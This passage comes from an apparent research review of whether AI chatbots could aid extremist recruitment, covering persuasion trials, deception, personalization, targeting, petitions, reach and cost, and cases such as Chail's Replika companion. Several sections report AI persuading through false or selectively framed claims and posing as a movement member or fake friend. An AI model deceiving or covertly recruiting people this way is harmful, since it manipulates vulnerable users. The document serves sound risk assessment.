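This estimate is rough because the researchers recruited people for each experiment separately, and participants in the truthful version were about 11 years younger on average. The AI also probably stuck to its task more often when some true evidence supported a theory, which would make honest persuasion look stronger than it is.

An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues think this is how the truthful version still raised belief. Without the rule, the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Nobody randomly varied the number of false claims in these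 comparisons, so they can't show that false claims add nothing. But they suggest that filtering out every false statement would leave much of the effect in place.

Lying may add less in ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the same study, the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims, but after adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones.

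The two sets of results may differ because they concern different topics. Most political policies have decent true arguments on both sides, so a persuader has little need to invent any, but a false conspiracy theory has fewer true arguments in its favor. Extremist movements often combine real grievances with false accounts of who is to blame. If so, lying would help an AI recruiter more in assigning blame than in describing the grievances.

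### What the large effect means

The 13.6-point rise corresponds to a standardized effect of g = 1.19, compared with 0.08 for propaganda in the Campbell review. Much of the difference comes from selecting participants who all began between 25 and 75. Their scores therefore had a standard deviation of only about 11 points, and dividing the rise by such a small spread gives a large g.

If participants' scores had instead been spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would have been about 29 points. The same 13.6-point change would then give a g of 0.47.

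The change in points may also be unusually large, because people who are unsure have less to give up by changing their minds. Costello and colleagues had a good reason to choose unsure participants, since committed believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways that would have made it hard to compare arguments for a theory with arguments against it. The results may apply reasonably well to someone who is already wavering when a recruiter finds them, but they provide little evidence about people who firmly reject violence.

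After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A worried parent would find it much harder to reverse the effect, since the researchers' correction came immediately and the second chatbot had a full transcript of the first conversation.

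In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. The proportion who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points after Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for the theory, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the AI argued against the theory, that proportion fell by 23.9 points across all four models. Extremist groups want supporters who spread their message, and these participants became more convinced without becoming much more willing to spread it. But nobody published anything, so the experiment measured only what participants said they would do.

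### Whether AI gains more from lying than people do

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues used human persuaders, which Costello and colleagues did not, and had them argue for both right and wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Persuader | Score when pushing the right answer | Score when pushing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
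| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

The human persuaders changed scores by the same amount whether they argued for right or wrong answers, while Claude changed scores more when it argued for wrong ones. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for more often than the answer a human argued for, by 3.5 percentage points when that answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong.

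Both Claude and the human persuaders did better with the truth after correcting for how many answers they could change. Seven in ten answers would have been right without persuasion, so a truthful persuader had much less room to change answers than a deceptive one. The persuasion rate corrects for this by counting only the answers that could be changed in the intended direction. When Claude told the truth, it changed about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. When it lied, it changed 22% of those that would otherwise have been right. The rates for humans were 26% and 11%. Claude's proportional advantage was therefore larger when it lied, at nearly twice the human rate compared with about 1.6 times when it told the truth.

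The advantage also depends on the model. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, the AI had no statistically significant lead over people overall or when it argued for correct answers. It led by 34.7% to 28.2% when it argued for wrong answers. However, the human figures came from the first experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of this lead.

Lying also reduced Claude's lead over the human persuaders, which began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline occurred when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues counted participants as having seen through a persuader if they remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After participants saw through Claude, their rate of going along with it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through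 a human made almost no difference to how often they went along afterward.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why people judged the AI more harshly. Perhaps people expect a computer to be right and a stranger to be wrong sometimes. If so, an AI posing as a person might lose less trust when caught in a lie, but it would risk losing far more if people discovered it was an AI.

### Warning people

People may resist an AI if they know that it is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a brief warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that the chatbot may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked about politics with an AI that was trying to change their views.

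The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable added benefit. The true percentage may be higher, because the AI nearly always argued against a participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without persuasion. No warning could prevent that part of the change.

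Telling people only that an AI wrote a message seems to have much less effect than telling them that the AI has a motive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, although most participants believed the label.

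Knowing that an AI will try to persuade them protects people only partly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI argue for candidates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, yet it still changed their preferences.

For recruitment, the warning experiments are most useful as a rough measure of how much a persuader gains when people aren't thinking about its motives. On political issues, that gain was about half of the persuasive effect. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. A company could show a warning in its own chatbot, but couldn't easily warn someone chatting with a fake person in a private group.

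### Passing as genuine

Extremist groups have their own vocabulary and habits of speech, so their members may quickly spot an impostor. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, tested whether AI-generated text could pass as genuine. They asked academics who had published research on the language of Islamic State magazines or incel forums to judge a mix of real and synthetic passages.

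*Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, reports early results from the project. When the experts did not know that any of the text was AI-generated, they attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87% of their judgements, one percentage point more often than real ones. They were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart when they knew that some of the text was AI-generated.

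The language model was much weaker than those available in 2026. It produced a lot of obvious junk, and most of the usable text needed small corrections from someone who knew the group's language. Newer models would presumably need less help.

These results measure credibility, meaning whether readers think a text is genuine, not whether it persuades them. The experts could be certain that Islamic State had written a paragraph and still find it repellent. A perfect imitation of the group's propaganda should persuade about as well as the real thing, which had no consistent effect on the young Americans Shortland and colleagues tested.

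Credibility matters more in a conversation. An AI that pretends to be a member of a movement has to sound like one before anyone will confide in it, and one wrong phrase could expose it. The survey suggests that AI could sound like a member in writing, at least for a paragraph. CREST says that longer texts needed more correction, so the result may not extend to an exchange of several weeks.

### Tailoring an argument

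"Personalization" can refer to at least three abilities: tailoring an argument to someone's known traits, choosing whom to approach, and remembering a person over months and using what they have said. Trials of AI persuasion have directly tested tailoring far more than the other two.

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same argument, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out. Suppose half of an audience moves 10 points after hearing an argument about unfairness and 6 after hearing one about danger, and the numbers are reversed for the other half. Giving everyone the same argument moves them 8 points on average, while giving each person the more effective one moves them 10. But if the persuader guesses right only 60% of the time, the average is 8.4, so tailoring adds only 0.4 points even though people differ.

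*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* has the most precise estimate of how much personalization adds to persuasion. Each of its 76,977 British participants talked to one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. To personalize them, the researchers gave a model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or trained it on such information along with nine facts such as age and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No personalization method added more than one point.

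Other changes increased persuasiveness much more. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion most, and the AI sent that reply.

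This kind of training made a small open model, which a group could run on its own computers, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. But training the second model took more than 56,000 conversations in which researchers had measured changes of opinion. An extremist group is unlikely to have comparable data on recruitment. It could train on political conversations instead, but what changes someone's opinion about taxes may not persuade them to join an extremist group.

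Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage from tailoring. They tested GPT-4 on immigration with 1,862 Americans and on education with another 1,819. Participants read a generic message, read one that drew on their traits and beliefs, or had a conversation with the AI. Each approach moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation was not clearly better than the generic message either.

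The study could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so it would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. It could also have missed the 41% benefit of conversation that the levers study found, since that would add only 1.2 points to the effect of a message that moves people by 3 points.

In the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, talking to the AI shifted candidate preference by 9.9 points. Removing personalization changed that effect by −1.6 points (−6.0 to 2.9), which could easily be chance. Telling the AI not to use facts cut the effect by 7.7 points.

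The results for turnout were less consistent. A personalized AI that backed Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two main candidates, raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with one that backed his opponent, Karol Nawrocki. Without personalization, the effect disappeared. This is relevant to recruitment because recruiters also spend much of their time trying to get sympathizers to act. But among Nawrocki's supporters, removing personalization if anything increased the effect, so the first result may be a fluke.

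Some earlier research was more favourable to personalization. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate more to a politician who used matching messages, but the effect was again small. A one-standard-deviation difference in how liberal someone was corresponded to a difference of about $2 out of $100. A message that people rate as persuasive also doesn't necessarily change their minds.

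These results don't show that responding to a particular person is unimportant, because even the "non-personalized" AI in the levers study could read what participants wrote and answer their objections. The 0.43 points are the extra effect of giving the AI a file about the person it was talking to. Nine facts and a short explanation of an opinion are also much less than a recruiter might learn from years of posts about a divorce, a lost job or a humiliating arrest.

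### Choosing and remembering people

Choosing the right people could matter far more than tailoring. If tailoring increased the AI's effect by 5% in the original invented example, the group would gain only about six recruits on top of its 110.

Suppose instead that, in a population of 100,000, only 1,000 people are open to recruitment, and a conversation raises their chance of joining by 10 percentage points but has no effect on anyone else. An AI that held 10,000 conversations at random would reach about 100 of the receptive people and add 10 recruits. If it could search people's posts well enough to include 500 receptive people among its 10,000, it would add 50 recruits, five times as many, although 95% of its conversations would still be with people who weren't receptive.

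To increase uplift, the AI would have to find people whose decision a conversation would change, and they aren't necessarily the people most likely to join. An AI that concentrated on people already looking for a way into a group could talk to many who went on to join, while adding hardly anyone who wouldn't have joined anyway.

Costello and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether such people can be found. They used machine learning to estimate how far different participants would move depending on which side the AI took. The estimated gap between hearing the case for a theory and the case against it was 39.1 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least movable. People who trusted AI moved more, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political identity, religiosity and age were not reliably related to how far people moved.

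Not all of that difference lies in the people themselves, because the calculation also took account of the model they had talked to and the theory they had chosen. The opportunity for a recruiter may therefore be smaller than it looks. A recruiter would also find it hard to tell from outside how much someone trusts AI. To test targeting, researchers would have to predict who was persuadable, approach them, and check whether they changed their views more than people chosen at random.

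The evidence on memory is indirect too. The week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues and the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues involved repeated contact with the same AI. Neither isolates the effect of memory, which would require giving two groups the same AI and erasing its memory of one group between conversations.

Memory of past conversations could help an AI recruiter return to an old grievance, drop an argument that had failed, or ask how a job interview went. It would also make deception easier to sustain. A person with 50 false friendships would struggle to keep invented details, such as a childhood or a dead brother, consistent for months. This would be much easier for software that can search every message it has sent.

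## Whether changed opinions lead to costly action

Most trials of AI persuasion measure agreement, but agreement alone doesn't make someone a recruit. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people signed real petitions and gave money to the organizations behind them.

### Real petitions

The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. About four in five participants talked with an AI that tried, without revealing its aim, to persuade them to sign one of these petitions. The rest talked with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Everyone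 could then sign by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

Persuasion raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used some newer models and different strategies. It also affected what people did with tiny sums of money. In the first experiment, persuasion led participants to give the organization 8p more of their bonus. It also made them 11.3 points more likely to keep the money they had raised with the organization when they could switch it to another charity. In the second, it made them 6.1 points more likely to direct 25p to the organization. In the most tedious task, participants could click a screen up to 100 times to earn 3p a click for the cause. Persuasion added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect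 was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

The experiments show that an AI can get people to act, at least when researchers pay them to have the conversation. But nobody argued for the petition to the control group, so the experiments provide evidence about the volume effect and don't show whether a human persuader would have collected as many signatures.

### Opinion and signing

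Hackenburg, Hewitt and their co-authors found that the effect of a persuasive conversation on support for the petition was almost no help in predicting how many signatures it added. Their first experiment had 15 conditions, each pairing one of five AI models with one of three kinds of persuasive conversation. They calculated each condition's effect on support and its effect on signing, and the correlation between the two was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These results suggest that researchers can't measure opinions as a substitute for the harder work of measuring behaviour.

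However, correlations based on 15 and 8 data points are very imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, and chance differences between small groups can hide a real pattern. The results therefore don't establish that effects on opinion and action are unrelated, but they do mean it isn't safe to assume that the most convincing chatbot is also the best at getting people to act.

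The results for factual information are stronger evidence, because they come from comparing randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, conversations built on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for conversations that followed a varied set of other instructions. The effects on signing were similar, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI free to combine all the strategies.

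In the debater and canvasser trials, AI changed opinions more than humans did, mostly, it seemed, because it could fit more facts into a conversation. If facts do little to make people act, some of that lead may be no use to a recruiter. But the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also beat canvassers at raising donations.

Opinions can still strongly affect what an individual does. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour are strongly correlated across people. This can be true even if, across chatbots, there is almost no correlation between how much they change opinions and how much they change behaviour. People who love football are more likely to go to matches, but an article that makes readers love football slightly more may sell fewer tickets than a reminder of when the match starts.

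### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes minds, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. The petition experiments seem to have produced both, in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who had.

The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs replicating. They did check that supporters' opinions hadn't stayed still merely because they were already at the top of the scale. Part of the pattern may arise because someone who strongly opposes a petition can become much less opposed and still not sign it, while a supporter may only need to be asked.

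If the same holds for extremism, the people most at risk from an AI recruiter may be those who already sympathize with a violent group but have never acted on it. A survey of the general public would include few of them, and it would measure changes of opinion, though these people could be recruited without changing their opinions.

A trial that measures only opinions can miss an effect on action. Suppose that 1% of the public sympathizes with a group, and that talking to an AI raises a sympathizer's chance of helping it from 2% to 12%. The conversation has no effect on anyone else, and nobody's opinion changes. A trial of 1,000 members of the public would include about ten sympathizers, and one more person would help the group. If a million people had the same conversation outside the trial, the group would gain 1,000 helpers. A trial could also find a large change of opinion among people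 who would never act for the cause.

### Radical opinion and radical action

The two-pyramids model ranks people separately by opinion and by action. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) divide the action pyramid into people who do nothing, activists (who stay within the law), radicals (who break it), and terrorists (who attack civilians). People can skip levels. Signing a petition moves someone from the bottom level to activism, while working for a violent group usually puts them at least one level higher.

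McCauley and Moskalenko compare polls with rough numbers of militants to show how few people with radical opinions ever act. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which would be about 50,000 adults in each country. The number of jihadists who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds. But nobody followed those 50,000 people to see what they did later, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how likely someone is to act after an AI has just changed their mind.

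In the model, people can also act without holding radical opinions. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, people have joined violent movements for revenge, for status, to escape their problems, or out of love for someone already involved. Some adopted the ideology only after joining. An AI that offered a lonely person company and a sense of importance might recruit them without changing their answers to a questionnaire about their beliefs.

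Some people hold extreme opinions for a long time without acting on them. Humam al-Balawi posted jihadist messages online for months and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few people with radical opinions act.

Schuurman (2020), in *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, reviews other explanations for why extremists don't turn to violence. They may fear arrest, death or loss of income, have families who depend on them, consider violence wrong or useless, or see a peaceful way to pursue their aims. Some are content to let others take the risks. Many join a movement to "be someone" and have little interest in doing anything for it. Schuurman cautions that many of these explanations lack strong evidence.

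*Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 103 European and North American extremists who became involved in terrorist violence with 103 who did not. Among those with usable records, 81% of the violent group had access to weapons, compared with 38% of the others. The violent extremists were also far more likely to follow a group or movement that unreservedly considered violence effective (78% compared with 17%). Raising children and having more self-control were associated with staying out of violence. A chatbot could argue that violence is an effective strategy, but it could less easily change a person's access to weapons or whether they have children.

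These studies are about violence, but recruitment is broader. Among extremists who stayed out of terrorist violence, 83% had joined an extremist group, compared with 56% of those who took part in it. So whatever kept the non-violent extremists from carrying out attacks did not stop most of them from joining a group.

There is also little reason to treat petitions as a first step towards violence. *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) found, in surveys of Americans and Ukrainians, that willingness to take legal political action was correlated with, but distinct from, willingness to take illegal or violent action. It found only mixed support for the idea that activism is a conveyor belt to radicalization. In Schuurman and Carthy's sample, 65% of the non-violent extremists had taken part in peaceful activism while radicalizing, compared with 25% of the violent ones.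 Activism may have given some extremists an alternative to violence, or people who dislike violence may choose activism. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) recommends promoting non-violent activism as a security measure.

### From a petition to a violent group

Signing a petition and joining a violent group are both actions, but they have little else in common.

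| | Signing in the experiments | Joining a violent group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A little typing and some emails | Time, money and perhaps a job or family ties |
| Legal danger | None | Arrest and prison |
| Secrecy | The form was part of the study | Members hide and may distrust newcomers |
| Moral barriers | Few, since the causes were lawful | Accepting that the group hurts people |
| Duration | Minutes | Months or years, with many chances to leave |

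Having to act publicly can deter as many people as the AI persuaded. *Why Are People Not Willing to Publicly Support Political Reform?* (Paler, Marshall and Atallah, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 2,496 people in Lebanon to sign a petition against the country's sectarian system of government. When signers could remain anonymous, 70% agreed. In a randomly chosen group whose names would become public, only 50% did. The paper attributes most of this gap to fear of punishment by political leaders, people's own religious communities, or family and friends. The gap is as large as the AI's effect in the second British experiment, although the countries and petitions were very different.

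Participation also drops quickly as legal activities become more demanding. In European surveys between 2002 and 2010, about a quarter of people had signed a petition in the previous year, but only 6–7% had joined a lawful demonstration (Klandermans 2015, *Collective Action*).

Secrecy could make it easier to join an extremist group, because a member's family need not find out, but it also makes the group harder to find and more careful about whom it accepts. Schuurman and Carthy think such groups are likely to turn away people who seem unreliable or erratic. An AI could completely persuade such a person without the group accepting them, though that person might still act alone.

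The effect of duration depends on whether the AI stays involved. If joining takes ten steps and people have an 80% chance of continuing at each one, about 11% of those who start will finish. If a single conversation raises that chance to 85% only at the first step, the share who finish barely changes. If the AI keeps in touch and raises it to 85% at every step, about 20% finish. The petition experiments tested one step, immediately after one conversation.

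Their results can't carry over in percentage points either, since hardly anyone joins a violent group. Suppose persuasion raises signing from 30% to 50%. If willingness to act follows a bell curve, that equals raising everyone's willingness by about half a standard deviation. For an act that one sympathizer in 1,000 takes, the same increase in willingness would raise the rate to five in 1,000. An increase in willingness a tenth as large would raise it to only 1.2 in 1,000. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for an act that is dangerous and that most people consider wrong.

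The petition result would be informative if many sympathizers have done nothing mainly because of inertia or because nobody has asked them. A short conversation can plausibly overcome either obstacle. These obstacles seem most likely to matter for small acts that take only minutes but still count as recruitment, such as sharing a group's propaganda or sending it a little money. The result would also be more useful if the AI's effect shrank only slowly as researchers gave people more reason not to sign, for example by publishing the names.

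A finding that AI persuasion produced additional signatures would be irrelevant to extremist recruitment if sympathizers hold back because they object to killing, fear prison or know nobody in the group, and an AI can't change any of that. It would also be irrelevant if the signatures came mostly from paid participants who went along with a harmless request while already filling in a survey.

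## How many people an AI recruiter could reach

In nearly every trial of AI persuasion, researchers pay people to talk to the AI, often for ten minutes or more. A recruiter's target has to notice a message, answer it and keep talking without being paid. If few people do, even a very persuasive AI will add few recruits.

The volume effect depends on both reach and persuasiveness, but reach can vary far more. In the trials, AI did at most about three times as well as the people it competed with. The share of people who will talk to it could range from under 1% to nearly 100% in a paid survey.

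### What a conversation costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate the reach and cost of AI persuasion in American politics. They divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that research on AI has mostly covered acceptance.

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people measured acceptance. In the first, participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The conversation and the video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the second, a newer model did no better than campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

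To measure how many people would start a conversation, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms. The first campaign cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one statement. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the AI. The second campaign offered people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 102 wrote something and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations with at least two statements, and 57,000 votes.

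Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ads on YouTube. This comparison is generous to the chatbot. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. Their calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot keeps its whole effect. An ad costs about five cents per viewer and has a lasting effect of 5 points in a survey, so the choice matters a great deal:

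$0.05/(0.05 × 0.01) = $100

$0.05/(0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

The claim that chatbots are cheaper is therefore weak. The paper's main conclusion, that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning, is safer, because a less generous assumption would only strengthen it. Newer models do better on the acceptance step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven of them changed attitudes more than campaign ads did, although a more persuasive model doesn't make anyone more likely to click on an ad.

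In the invented example from the beginning, AI lets a group hold 9,000 extra conversations. At the prices on Meta, these would cost roughly $24,000 to $33,000, which some groups could afford. But about a million people would have to see the ad, and hardly any of them would be open to recruitment. Meta would also be unlikely to accept an ad for a violent group. The ads behind these prices came from a university, which probably made people more willing to respond. A recruiter would do better to look for sympathizers and write to them.

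### Writing to sympathizers

The closest real measure of how sympathizers respond comes from a programme that tried to draw them away from extremism. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes the programme, which was run by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism. Counsellors, former extremists and survivors of attacks sent unsolicited Facebook messages to people who seemed to support extremism.

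They wrote to 569 people. Of these, 112 replied, 76 continued for at least five messages, and 8 showed some sign that the conversation had affected them, such as saying it had changed their mind or asking to continue it elsewhere. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the messages affected even those eight.

About 13% of the people contacted therefore had a sustained conversation, roughly 15 times the rate for two-statement conversations on Meta. A recruiter might get more replies because he agrees with the person, or fewer because sympathizers may suspect that an eager stranger works for the police. Skill also made a large difference, with the most successful team member getting replies from 46% of the people they contacted.

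The programme also shows how much a shortage of staff can limit reach. ISD selected 814 people but had enough staff to contact only 70% of them. AI could have written to the rest, but it would soon have run out of suitable people. ISD began with 42,000 accounts that had engaged with relevant pages, and software picked out about 7,000 that seemed to use violent or dehumanizing language. Staff reviewed 1,600 of these and chose about half. If the rest of the 7,000 were similar, about 3,600 people were suitable in all. At the same response rate, writing to all of them would have led to fewer than 500 sustained conversations, about six times as many as ISD had.

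A wider search would find more people, but 9,000 sustained conversations would require about 67,000 sympathizers like these.

### Who approaches whom

An AI can also reach people who come to it. Some users seek out an extremist persona, like the Islamic State character that tried to recruit Hall. Others tell an ordinary chatbot or companion app about a grievance, and it agrees with them, although no recruiter is involved.

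Whether these conversations count as recruitment depends on what the person does next. Someone who joins a group after its AI contacts him is clearly a recruit. So is someone who seeks out a persona and then acts for the movement it represents, even if the persona's maker meant it as a joke. Hall believes terrorist chatbots already exist in the form of "fun and satirical models", according to PA News' *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. Someone who attacks alone over a private grievance is not a recruit, even if a companion app has reinforced that grievance.

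Lone attackers who adopt a group's cause are harder to classify. Hall writes that the lone actors who now dominate the threat in Great Britain can plausibly be described as part of a "virtual movement". He also cites a British tribunal's view that an organization doesn't need a hierarchy, only steps towards a shared purpose and some interaction between individuals. Someone who has talked only to software would not meet even that loose test. But he would count as a recruit in the sense used here if he acted on behalf of a group, even one that had never heard of him.

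A persona reaches only people who look for it, and surveys suggest that few people ever search for extremist material. General chatbots have a far larger audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading ones as early as March 2025.

But most widely used chatbots push back against extremist ideas. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots and companion apps with messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They rated about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems as high risk, compared with 162 out of 180 from Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab. Arya presumably has far fewer users, many of whom may have chosen it for its politics.

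One response in 30 could still matter to someone who talks to an AI companion every day. Companions gave riskier responses than general chatbots. As conversations went on, the average risk score for mainstream systems rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a scale from one to five. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so these figures don't measure how many real users receive such responses.

### Planning, motive and membership in known cases

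Hall said in his 2025 report that the threat from terrorists' use of generative AI was "purely theoretical" without more evidence of such use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. There is now plenty of that evidence, but most of it concerns planning.

ICCT's *Tell Me How to Make a Bomb* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT looked for cases where AI helped prepare attacks and deliberately excluded propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a tracker with more than 30 public cases, which the organization links to over 70 deaths. It also covers cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". Neither total shows how many of the people involved had been persuaded of anything by AI or brought into a group by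 it. The link between these deaths and AI also doesn't mean that AI caused them.

Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, tries to separate AI's role in planning from its influence on the attacker in five cases from 2025 and 2026. He sees most of them mainly as cases of planning. The clearest exception is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT kept track of the shooter's grievances for months and responded with the empathy of a close friend. Varga, whose company developed a system for monitoring conversations with AI, describes no case in which a chatbot drew someone into a group.

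One of his five cases may not involve extremism. A 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three fellow pupils after using ChatGPT to prepare. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that the boy wanted to do something "significant" and gave no political motive.

The best-documented case of a chatbot strengthening someone's motive is Jaswant Singh Chail's. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika, and its replies at times reassured him about his plan.

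However, Chail had the plan before he started using the chatbot. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), he had the idea of killing the Queen early in 2021 and applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

One psychiatrist thought the chatbot's support may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Another thought he was particularly vulnerable to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. But the chatbot, Sarai, had also told him that his purpose was to live, and he told police that he remembered this when he decided to give himself up. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic by the time of the attempt, and nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that a group had recruited him. In December 2025, GNET still described his radicalization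 as "seemingly unique".

### Why the cases don't give a rate

To calculate how often chatbots lead people to violence or recruitment, we would need to know how many people had similar conversations and then did nothing. Public records can't show this, though AI companies' chat logs might. The number of cases involving chatbots will also rise as chatbots become more common, even if they influence nobody. If 30% of would-be attackers use a chatbot only because 30% of everyone does, 30 of every 100 plots will involve AI.

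Cook reports that EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including foiled and failed ones, and arrested 486 people suspected of terrorist links. These numbers give a sense of scale, but ICCT's eleven plots can't be expressed as a share of them because the plots cover a longer period and include some in North America.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. When someone asks a chatbot about an attack, investigators can find the questions on a seized phone and prosecutors can use them in court. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to send money to a group, or talked out of violence, may never attract attention. Varga argues that existing monitoring could not detect the use of AI in almost all of his cases. The lists could therefore be missing most AI recruits, if there are any.

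Even complete records wouldn't show what people would have done without AI. Chail's is a rare case where the dates help answer that, because he had the plan and the weapon before he started using the chatbot.

Official assessments give a rough check on the largest estimates. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 reports from security and intelligence services in 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025, and found that the overall threat had persisted without fundamentally changing. That is some evidence against a huge effect by then, but a modest increase in recruitment could easily go unnoticed in such broad assessments.

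### What limits reach and what extends it

AI's clearest advantage is cheap labour. At a few cents per conversation, a group could answer everyone who wrote to it and stay in touch with them for months. It could also write in languages that none of its members speak. Davey and colleagues note that recruiters tend to build trust in private chats, where friends and moderators are less likely to notice and object.

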